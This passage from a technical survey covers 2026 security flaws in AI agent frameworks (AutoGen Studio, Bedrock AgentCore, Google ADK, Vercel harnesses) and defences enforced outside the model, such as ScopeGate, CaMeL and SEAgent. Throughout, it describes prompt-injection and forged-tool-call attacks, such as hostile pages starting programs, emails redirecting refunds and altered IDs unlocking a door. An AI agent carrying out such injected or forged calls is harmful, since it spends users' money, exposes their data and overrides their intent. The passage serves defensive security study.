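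- The service decided whether to accept a connection by checking that it came from the same computer (CWE-1385, missing origin validation).
- The authentication code skipped the MCP part of the service, because the developers expected that part to do its own check. It did not (CWE-306, missing authentication). Turning on sign-in therefore protected the rest of the application but left this part open.
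- The request specified which program to start, and the service had no list of permitted programs (CWE-78, command injection).

Software has long relied on requests being local as a reason to trust them. A service that listens only on localhost, the address a computer uses for itself, is not directly reachable from the internet, and other programs on the machine are usually there because its owner installed them. When both conditions hold, a local request probably comes from someone the owner trusts.

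Web browsers were already an exception, because they run code from strangers' pages on the user's machine. When a page tries to open this kind of connection, the browser therefore reports which site the page came from, and the service can refuse requests from unfamiliar sites.

When an agent can browse the web, the fact that a request is local is a much poorer guide to whether it can be trusted. The owner installed the agent, but strangers can influence which pages it opens, and some agents also have tools that run code or connect to other services without a browser. The address shows only that a request came from the same machine, not whether it originated with the owner, the model or the author of a web page. Microsoft calls the agent a confused deputy because the page uses the agent's position on the developer's computer.

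Microsoft says the hostile page's connection passed the origin check but doesn't explain why. A browser normally reports the page's own site even when an agent is operating the browser, so the page should have failed the check. The argument about local trust doesn't depend on this detail, because an origin check only works against browsers and an agent may have other ways to connect.

For the demonstration, the researchers built an agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a hostile one. When the agent opened the page, a script on it connected to AutoGen Studio and started the computer's calculator. The model did not have to follow any instruction on the page, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected a user who asked for a summary of it. An attacker might also use prompt injection to get an agent to visit the page. Microsoft says its injection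 detector could catch that step, but not the script that runs afterwards.

AutoGen's maintainers changed the service to store the details of the program to start and give out a single-use identifier for them, so a connection can no longer specify a program. They also put the MCP part behind normal authentication, which helps only if the operator has turned authentication on. Both changes limit who can choose the program. Microsoft separately advises developers of similar services to allow only certain programs, regardless of who chooses them.

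Accounts differ on who was exposed. Microsoft says the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public catalogue from which Python developers install packages. Its researchers inspected version 0.4.2.2, the current release at the time, and found no MCP service in it. The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both.

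The two accounts agree about the stable release, which developers get unless they ask for a pre-release. But Microsoft also says that only people who built AutoGen Studio from the GitHub source code were exposed, which is inconsistent with the pre-release builds. In June both builds were still available, while the fix was only on GitHub, in commit b047730 and later. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own tests.

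Owners can also reduce the risk from other local services by running a browsing agent in a separate container or virtual machine. The agent's requests then no longer come from the developer's own machine, so a local origin is again a somewhat better sign that a request can be trusted.

### CoreBreak: tool calls that no model had made

A framework's conversation record holds earlier tool calls as well as people's messages, and applications often save it and reload it later. Before running a tool call from such a record, a framework should verify that the model made the call.

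A group of flaws disclosed in July and August 2026, known as CoreBreak, arose because products from three companies did not check this properly.

**Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.** AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs the agent loop for customers in a service called the AgentCore harness. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the service could run a tool call sent by the caller as if the model had produced it. Such a call bypassed the model and any security controls attached to the model.

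An attacker had to be an authenticated user and could use only the tools that the customer had configured, so the flaw could not be exploited on a harness without tools. AWS fixed it on its own servers by 31 July, and customers did not have to act. AWS published the bulletin on 4 August and credited Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber with reporting the flaw.

Authenticated users could already ask the model to use those tools, so the flaw mattered most where the model was supposed to refuse. Suppose a shop's assistant has a refund tool, and the developer has told the model never to refund more than €50. A caller who bypassed the model could request any amount the tool accepted. If the tool enforced the limit, bypassing the model would gain the caller very little.

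Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers require a person's confirmation before a tool runs. ADK's documentation gives the example of a tool that reimburses expenses. *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that could let ADK accept a forged confirmation, because it did not fully check confirmations against the tool calls they were meant to approve.

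An attacker first needed a way to alter the session's stored history. Google's severity score of 9.3 is for an attack over the network that requires no account and no special conditions. That score may be right for an application that loads its history from an exposed source. If only the application can write to the history, the attacker would need another flaw first. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists 2.5.0 as the fixed version of the Python package.

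**Vercel's harness packages.** Vercel, a web-hosting company, publishes packages that connect other software to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent works in a sandbox, but developers can give it tools that run on the host, for example to look up a password or deploy a website. A relay carries the tool calls from the sandbox to the host.

NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* describe the same flaw in the Codex and OpenCode packages, respectively. In both packages, the relay could accept a request because the program sending it resembled an approved helper, without checking that the model had made a matching tool call. Other code in the sandbox could therefore use the host's tools.

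The flaw has a severity score of 6.3. The attack worked only on Linux, during an active session with at least one host tool, and with untrusted code already running in the sandbox. Untrusted code is fairly common in a coding agent's sandbox, though, because software projects routinely download packages written by strangers, and one reason to use a sandbox is to contain such code.

The public records are inconsistent about which package and versions are affected. NVD's entry for the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package by mistake. Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026), a copy of the CVE record, has the right product in its title. For the OpenCode package, the description gives 1.0.28 as the fixed version, but the field for affected versions in Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) includes everything before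 1.0.29. Updating either package to at least 1.0.29 avoids the uncertainty.

### Checking where a tool call came from

The missing safeguard was a provenance check, which establishes where something came from. Let $M$ be the set of tool calls that the framework has itself received from the model in the current session and has not yet run. Before running tool $f$ with arguments $p$, the framework checks that

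$$(f, p) \in M,$$

and it then removes the pair from $M$.

The check has to cover the exact arguments, because otherwise a genuine request to pay €20 could authorise a payment of €20,000. Removing the pair stops anyone from using one genuine request to make the same payment twice. The framework also has to keep $M$ where neither the caller nor code in the sandbox can change it.

Vercel's fix follows this design closely. The relay now accepts a request only if its tool name and input match a tool call that the connecting software has observed the model make. Each authorisation works once and expires soon. AWS's simpler fix rejects caller-supplied tool calls before they reach the agent loop. *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent framework Strands Agents, makes developers responsible for keeping untrusted tool calls out of the history.

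A provenance check cannot show that the user wanted the action. If a stranger's email leads the model to forward a private document, the tool call will pass the check because the model did make it. Checks that run outside the model and examine what each call would do can help against both such calls and forged ones.

### Flaws that appear only when tools are combined

A tool call can be genuine while its arguments come from an unsafe source. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find and apply a fix for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but the result is that a stranger's program runs on the user's machine.

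*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 popular open-source agent applications, with 998 tools between them, for flaws of this kind and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of these, 302 (83%) required more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have found only the other 63.

| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | 121 |
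| Server-side request forgery | 97 |
| Code injection | 79 |
| SQL injection | 45 |
| Injection into text templates | 23 |
| Total | 365 |

Hostile material came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content, such as a web page, in 140. The outside-content cases are the main concern for an agent with a single trusted user, but both kinds matter for an application open to the public.

The counts cover flaws that Wu and colleagues could reproduce in their own environment and don't measure how likely an attack is. Their software deliberately steered the agents towards the suspected flaws, which would seldom happen in ordinary use. The counts also depend on the setup. For example, some of the flaws won't appear in an application that can't make outgoing network requests. But the researchers used GPT-4o, an old model, for parts of their search, and they expect a stronger one to find more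 flaws.

Of the 998 tools, 199 contained a sink, so some of the 365 flaws must end in the same tool. Restricting what such a tool accepts could fix several flaws at once. For instance, Wu and colleagues suggest replacing a tool that runs any command with one that runs a fixed command and checks the values filled into it. A tool that fetches web addresses could be limited to an allowlist of sites.

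Wu and colleagues also want data passed between tools to carry a record of which tool produced it and whether it originally came from the user or from outside. Software could then refuse to use text from a web page as a database command, even if the text had been saved to a local file in between. They propose these defences but do not test them.

Such records are easiest to keep when one tool passes a file directly to another. When the model reads the data and writes the next argument itself, these records have the same limit as OpenClaw's records of where messages came from.

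### The failed assumptions side by side

The standard weakness classes don't show what these flaws have in common. Microsoft's advisory lists Semantic Kernel's search flaw as an exposed dangerous function (CWE-749), which would describe the file-transfer flaw at least as well. The Google and Vercel flaws fall under incorrect authorisation (CWE-863), and AutoJack falls under three other classes. A developer who searched a vulnerability database for any one class would miss most of the related cases.

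| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Weakness class | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030 | A search argument from the model is only data | Exposed dangerous function (CWE-749) | Code runs on the agent's host | Allowlist of permitted constructs; Python 1.39.4 |
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592 | Only developers' code will call the file-transfer function | Developer function exposed to the model, with no check on file locations | Files written to the host from the sandbox | Function withdrawn from the model; .NET 1.71.0 |
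| AutoGen Studio, AutoJack | A request from the same machine comes from someone trusted | Missing origin validation, missing authentication, command injection (CWE-1385, 306, 78) | A web page starts programs on the developer's machine | Program details kept on the server, authentication applied; GitHub commit b047730 |
| Amazon AgentCore, CVE-2026-18830 | A tool call in the conversation came from the model | Insufficient input validation | An authenticated caller runs configured tools without the model | Tool calls from callers rejected; AWS's servers, by 31 July 2026 |
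| Google ADK, CVE-2026-18236 | A confirmation in the history is genuine | Incorrect authorisation (CWE-863) | Unauthorised tools run | Stricter validation of confirmations; Python 2.5.0 |
| Vercel harness packages, CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651 | A program that looks like the approved helper is passing on the model's calls | Incorrect authorisation (CWE-863) | Code in the sandbox uses the host's tools | Single-use authorisation matched to the model's call; 1.0.29 is safe for both |

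## 2025 and 2026: limits enforced outside the model

Many of the fixes described so far repaired one bug at a time. A broader approach is to assume that the model will sometimes request a harmful action, and to make sure that the action fails. For example, a hostile email might lead an assistant to request a $4,000 refund, but the company loses nothing if the payment software rejects the request.

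Without outside checks, some models resist attacks much better than others. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 language models against eight attack scenarios. Among the models that completed the evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. When a separate program checked every tool call, no attack succeeded on any of the 15 models. The program did not try to recognise hostile text, so an attacker could not get past it by rewording the text.

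### Checking every tool call

Most agent frameworks limit which tools the model can call, a control security engineers call capability gating. An agent with a refund tool can still request a refund of any amount for any account. Per-call authorization closes this gap by checking each tool call and its arguments outside the model before the call runs.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All limit which tools the model can use, but none checks the values in each call by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with the model's arguments. They may check that an account number has the right form, but not that it belongs to the right person. Stripe's toolkit has a list of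 permitted actions and supports restricted keys, but neither limits the amount or the customer in a particular payment.

These are design choices that leave the check to whoever builds the application. Mellafe Zuvic does not present them as vulnerabilities or claim any CVE numbers. Stripe's servers may perform checks that are not in the public code. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) independently reached the same conclusion about the defaults in LangChain and LangGraph.

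Mellafe Zuvic also built a gate called ScopeGate, which applies five stages in order:

1. Scope: the operator must have listed the tool.
2. Authorization: arguments such as the destination account must be on the operator's lists of permitted values.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a valid number between zero and a maximum.
4. Idempotency: a payment needs a unique key from a trusted source, which helps to stop the same payment from going through twice.
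5. Default deny: the gate rejects any call that fails a stage or causes an error.

In symbols, let $F$ be the listed tools, $V_k$ the permitted values for argument $k$, $a$ the amount and $m$ the ceiling. For a payment tool $f$ with arguments $p$,

$$\text{allow}(f,p) \iff f \in F \,\wedge\, \big(p_k \in V_k \text{ for every } k \text{ with a list}\big) \,\wedge\, 0 \le a \le m \,\wedge\, \text{key present}.$$

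Suppose a support agent may refund a 40-dollar order. The operator has capped refunds at 100 dollars and allows them only to the account that paid for the order. Text in an email then leads the model to request a refund of 4,000 dollars to another account.

| Refund the model requests | Scope | Authorization | Money ceiling | Result, if the key is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dollars to the customer | Pass | Pass | Pass | Runs |
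| 4,000 dollars to another account | Pass | Fail | Not reached | Denied |
| 4,000 dollars to the customer | Pass | Pass | Fail | Denied |
| 100 dollars to the customer | Pass | Pass | Pass | Runs |

The authorization stage stops the attack, and the ceiling would have stopped it if the attacker had changed only the amount. In the last row, a dishonest customer gets 60 dollars too much. The application could prevent this by taking the ceiling from its own order records at the start of the conversation. The formula also lets arguments without a list pass unchecked, so default deny protects an operator who forgets to list a tool but not one who forgets to restrict an argument.

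Mellafe Zuvic tested the same unauthorised payout in LangChain with and without ScopeGate, using a simulated merchant. LangChain's default code made the payout, while ScopeGate blocked it. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 hostile calls in a prepared set and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again. The tests caught an earlier prototype accepting an invalid amount.

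ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in one test, but a gate that blocked a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time, since $0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$.

The gate works the same way whatever caused the model's bad request, whether a hidden backdoor in the model or a hostile email. But the operator has to keep the rules where the model cannot influence them. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even if the policy is prepared in advance.

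### CaMeL: planning before reading

Lists of permitted values work well for a shop that pays a few known accounts, but less well for an assistant that writes to new people every day. Other designs therefore take into account where a value came from.

The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. Willison explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

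1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a single value in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the email.
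5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags. If the address is unfamiliar, the policy can refuse or ask the user.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's tags record a value's sources and who may read it. Willison's original proposal had no such tags. A hostile email could not add a step to the plan, but it could lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the reminder would go there.

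This method is called information-flow control. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use a simple version in which each value $v$ has a label $L(v)$ that can contain $U$ for untrusted and $S$ for secret. A value computed from $x$ and $y$ receives both labels:

$$L(g(x,y)) = L(x) \cup L(y).$$

A tool then accepts an argument $p$ only if $L(p) \subseteq P$, where $P$ is the set of labels that the policy permits for that argument. A payment tool might refuse any recipient labelled $U$, and a tool that posts to a public website might refuse any text labelled $S$. Summarising or translating a text does not remove its labels.

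#### What the plan guarantees

CaMeL's fixed plan protects control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs but cannot add one. CaMeL's policies protect data flow, meaning the values that go into each call.

Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of user task and attack in the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark. In 97, the plan alone was enough to stop the attack, because the attack needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. In the other 47, the plan might already contain everything the attacker needed, so the defence depended on the policies.

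Ji and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of attack in a simulated smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give a relative access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Hostile text in the message changed the ID, so CaMeL followed its plan exactly but still let a stranger in. A policy against untrusted IDs would have blocked the attack, but also the owner's request, because the correct ID was in the same message.

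Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's software can miss some dependencies between values, so it protects less in practice than its design implies.

#### What it costs in completed tasks

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures cited in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 legitimate runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off.

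CaMeL can reduce task success even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent directs several others. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the model had to write its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an empty file can look elsewhere, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan allowed for it. The smaller drop for stronger models suggests that better planning reduces these failures, but it won't help when a policy forbids something the task requires.

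Results for FIDES, a related design, also vary widely. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports "a modest loss in utility". In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), however, an agent with AgentDojo's built-in defence completed 83.7% of tasks, but only 33.2% when the FIDES policy was added. With a looser policy based on where data came from, it completed 62.5%. These studies used different models and settings, so their figures cannot be used to rank the designs, but they show that the choice of policy can matter as much as the mechanism that enforces it.

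#### Several agents, each with its own plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a group of agents can be vulnerable even if each one uses CaMeL. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains hostile text. The coordinator puts the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treats the whole instruction as a trusted request and adds a step that emails the data to an outsider.

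Their fix, multi-CaMeL, uses two channels between agents: one for instructions, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and one for data, which the receiving planner never sees. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra channel lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

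The security results come mostly from older models. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark could not show whether CaMeL made that model any safer. The argument for multi-CaMeL is stronger than these averages indicate, because it protects the planners by keeping untrusted text away from them. Even a stronger attack text could not reach them, as long as the software tracks the data correctly.

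### SEAgent: following the path of information

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which lets an agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, as agents normally do, rather than requiring a fixed plan. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of the session in which each user, agent, tool and database is a node and each arrow is a transfer of information. If an agent reads a web page and then tries to send an email, the graph contains a path from the web tool through the agent to the email tool.

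Operators label the nodes in advance. A tool's label records whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. It also records whether the tool's results are trustworthy and whether they are private. Databases have labels for trust and privacy, and agents have one for trust.

Each rule combines a path with conditions on the labels. One rule blocks a path from unfiltered external content to any tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Because the conditions apply to labels, a few rules can cover many tools, including new ones, once someone has labelled them. A rule can also check particular arguments, for example that an email address belongs to a trusted domain.

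When the agent requests a tool, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules, most specific first, and applies the first match. The rule can allow the call, deny it or refer it to the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas ScopeGate would deny it. This makes SEAgent easier to add to an existing agent but, as with any blocklist, harmful calls that no rule covers go through.

The graph is especially useful when agents work together. Ji and colleagues describe a home with a smart-lock agent and a search agent from an outside supplier. The search agent cannot open the door, but it can ask the lock agent to. Checking only the final call would show a trusted agent using its own tool. SEAgent's graph contains the whole path, from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the door, and a rule against such paths blocks the call. The evidence is a case study, because no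 large benchmark for such attacks existed.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured task performance on different benchmarks, so it is unclear how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the same rules would have blocked. On API-Bank, a set of tool-use tasks, accuracy was 68.3% with SEAgent and 73.0% without it.

SEAgent raised two false alarms in a version of that test. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would end the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let strangers' text influence those tools.

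Checking the rules took about 6 milliseconds or less on average. SEAgent's memory system can add more time. It clears the agent's context after each round so that hostile text does not stay there, then uses another model to select what the next round needs. On short tasks with one tool, this increased the average time from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. On longer travel-planning tasks, the time hardly changed and the number of tokens fell by about a third, because the context no longer included the agent's whole history.

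SEAgent assumes the tools are trustworthy. It would not protect a user from a malicious MCP server that steals files in the background, because the theft would never appear in the graph.

### Isolation and narrow credentials

Operators can also limit what an agent's process and accounts can reach. These limits apply even to actions the framework never recorded as tool calls, such as those of a program the agent started.

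| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Which files and networks the agent's code can reach | Harm through files and connections the task needs |
| Separate identity | Which accounts and records the agent can use | Misuse of the rights the agent still has |
| Short-lived keys | How long a stolen key works | Misuse before the key expires |

#### A sandbox with a way out

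Singh and Srinivasa tested a sandbox on a coding agent whose tasks included uploading a status report. In some configurations, the sandbox had no network connection, which removed one element of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out. They observed no harm from attacks in these configurations, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another because it could not upload anything.

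They then added a program outside the sandbox that sent requests to an approved service. The uploads worked again, but when hostile text led the agent to include a secret, the program sent that too. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", meaning that approving an address does not approve everything the agent might send there.

A check on the content allowed every legitimate upload, but some secrets still got through. A stricter rule, which permitted only the exact report the task called for, stopped both attacks in a small test but also rejected both legitimate reports because of harmless differences in formatting. A version that ignored these differences accepted both reports and still stopped the attacks. These last tests had only 16 runs in all, with one model, so they show that the approach can work but not how reliable it is. It also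 works only for tasks where someone can specify the correct content in advance.

#### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent that works under its owner's account has all the owner's rights, but an agent with a separate identity can have fewer. For example, a company might let its scheduling agent read calendars and nothing else, so malicious instructions in an invitation could not lead it to open payroll records.

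Kodathala's aiAuthZ also distinguishes among the people who give an agent instructions. The gateway runs on a separate machine, where the agent cannot read or change the rules. Each user's message has a cryptographic signature, and the agent can use a tool only for a limited time after a verified message. A stranger in a shared chat can write that the owner has approved a transfer, but cannot produce the owner's signature, so the gateway applies the stranger's permissions.

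Signatures cannot stop every injection. If the owner asks for a summary of an email and the email contains hostile instructions, the resulting tool calls still have the owner's authority. Kodathala acknowledges that only the rules on arguments and frequency limit the damage in that case.

The gateway also holds the passwords and keys. The agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway supplies access only after it has approved the call. An intruder who copies everything on the agent's machine therefore finds no long-lived keys, unlike the intruders who broke into Langflow servers. Short-lived keys also limit the damage from theft. A key that expires after ten minutes is useless to a thief who finds it the next day, but a thief who uses it immediately still has time to copy a small database.

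These checks add little delay, at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision in Kodathala's measurements. They work only if every route to a sensitive action goes through the gateway, so operators also have to switch off any built-in tools that can bypass it to perform the same actions.

### Who writes the rules

All these designs depend on rules that people must write and maintain. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's main limitations, Willison reports. He has worked in application security for two decades and says he struggles with such policies himself. Relying on ordinary users to think about them makes him "deeply nervous".

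*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that in current products, software usually enforces developers' rules, while users' rules tend to end up as text in the model's prompt. Five of the 14 policy layers it examined in products relied on the model to obey such text. Hostile text can therefore override a rule like "never email my clients" in a settings file, though the user who wrote it may believe it is a firm limit.

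Models could write the rules instead, but they make mistakes that are hard to notice. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model wrote each policy in a single attempt. Of the policies meant to deny an action, 62.5% had incorrect denial rules. Some passed every syntax check but enforced nothing.

Mondl and Maisel's *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a process in which one model turns written instructions and tool descriptions into formal rules, another criticises the result, and software verifies the rules. On a medical benchmark, the resulting policies covered substantially more of the written requirements than rules earlier researchers coded by hand. Formal verification can prove that a policy has a stated property, but someone still has to judge whether that property is what the organisation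 using it wanted.

Mellafe Zuvic would reject this process because a model writes the rules. The objection is strongest when that model has read the same hostile text as the agent, since the text could then corrupt both the agent's tool call and the rule meant to stop it. The objection is weaker when the model sees only trusted documents and a person reviews the result. Even then, the model could make ordinary mistakes or contain a hidden backdoor. Review and testing can reduce these risks but not rule them out.

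### Open-ended tasks

Rules are harder to write for a general assistant than for a refund agent, because the assistant's tasks vary so much. One day it might be asked to plan a conference.

*ActGov* (2026) tests how well its system's rules, which are generated from examples of legitimate tasks and attacks, work on unfamiliar tasks. The agent completed 76.7% of the test tasks without any defence, 60.0% with rules from similar tasks, and only 10.0% with rules from a different benchmark. A company that copies another company's policy could therefore find that its agent is safe mainly because it completes very few tasks.

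*Sapien* (2026) argues that the rules should change with each request. Its software has a model write a policy from the user's trusted prompt, then enforces that policy on every later tool call. When the software blocks a call, it tells the agent how to recover. For the conference, the policy might permit emails to the speakers but not deletion of the organiser's files. Hostile text that arrives later cannot alter the policy, which partly answers Mellafe Zuvic's objection.

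This doesn't help when the prompt contains too little information, as in a request to do whatever the latest email says. TypeGuard is a similar defence, and Garby and colleagues report that its developers found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, TypeGuard's policies reduced the number completed from 15 to 8.

Garby and colleagues propose an explicit exception, which they call endorsement. A plan can mark a particular piece of untrusted data, such as the contents of a bill the user has asked the agent to pay, as acceptable for a particular purpose. The planner must decide this before the agent reads the data. The exception appears in the program, so an auditor can find it, and it does not weaken the separate protection for secrets.

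The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that their system enforces its labels correctly. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies on, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Removing endorsement stopped both attacks but also caused several legitimate tasks to fail.

### When every value is permitted

Both successful attacks were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. The agent follows the user's instructions exactly and every label is correct, so only the meaning of the document is wrong. CaMeL's designers reported the same case among their failures and placed it outside the threats they aimed to stop.

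A list of approved payees can sometimes help, because it would block a payment to the attacker whatever instructions the file contains. Kodathala's gateway has rules of this kind, and in AgentDojo's banking tasks it blocked all seven harmful calls that the agents made. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, who was not on the list. A company can accept that delay for large payments and allow small payments to new payees up to a limit, so that a successful fraud costs, say, 50 dollars instead of the whole account.

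Harm can also build up over several calls. Under the 100-dollar ceiling from the earlier example, an agent could still issue 40 refunds totaling 4,000 dollars. If each one goes to the permitted account with a new key, they will all pass ScopeGate's stages. Kodathala includes limits on how often an agent may use a tool, and *Sapien*'s rules can depend on earlier calls. A rule capping total refunds at the price of the order would stop the excess, and would be simpler and more precise than a frequency limit.

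Some rules require an agent to take a particular step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. CaMeL's policies run when the agent calls a tool, so they are not a natural way to express such a rule. CaMeLoT, an addition to CaMeL, checks the whole plan before anything runs. If the plan could end with an incident still open, CaMeLoT reports the path that leads there, and the privileged model can repair the plan. Checking early also catches a forbidden last step before the agent has done all the others. The method can reject some safe plans because it considers more paths than the program might take.

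When no rule settles a case, most designs ask a person. However, Wang (2026) found in *Approval Laundering* that human approval does not by itself guarantee that the action that runs is the one the person approved. A spending limit or a block on network access should therefore stay in force after approval.
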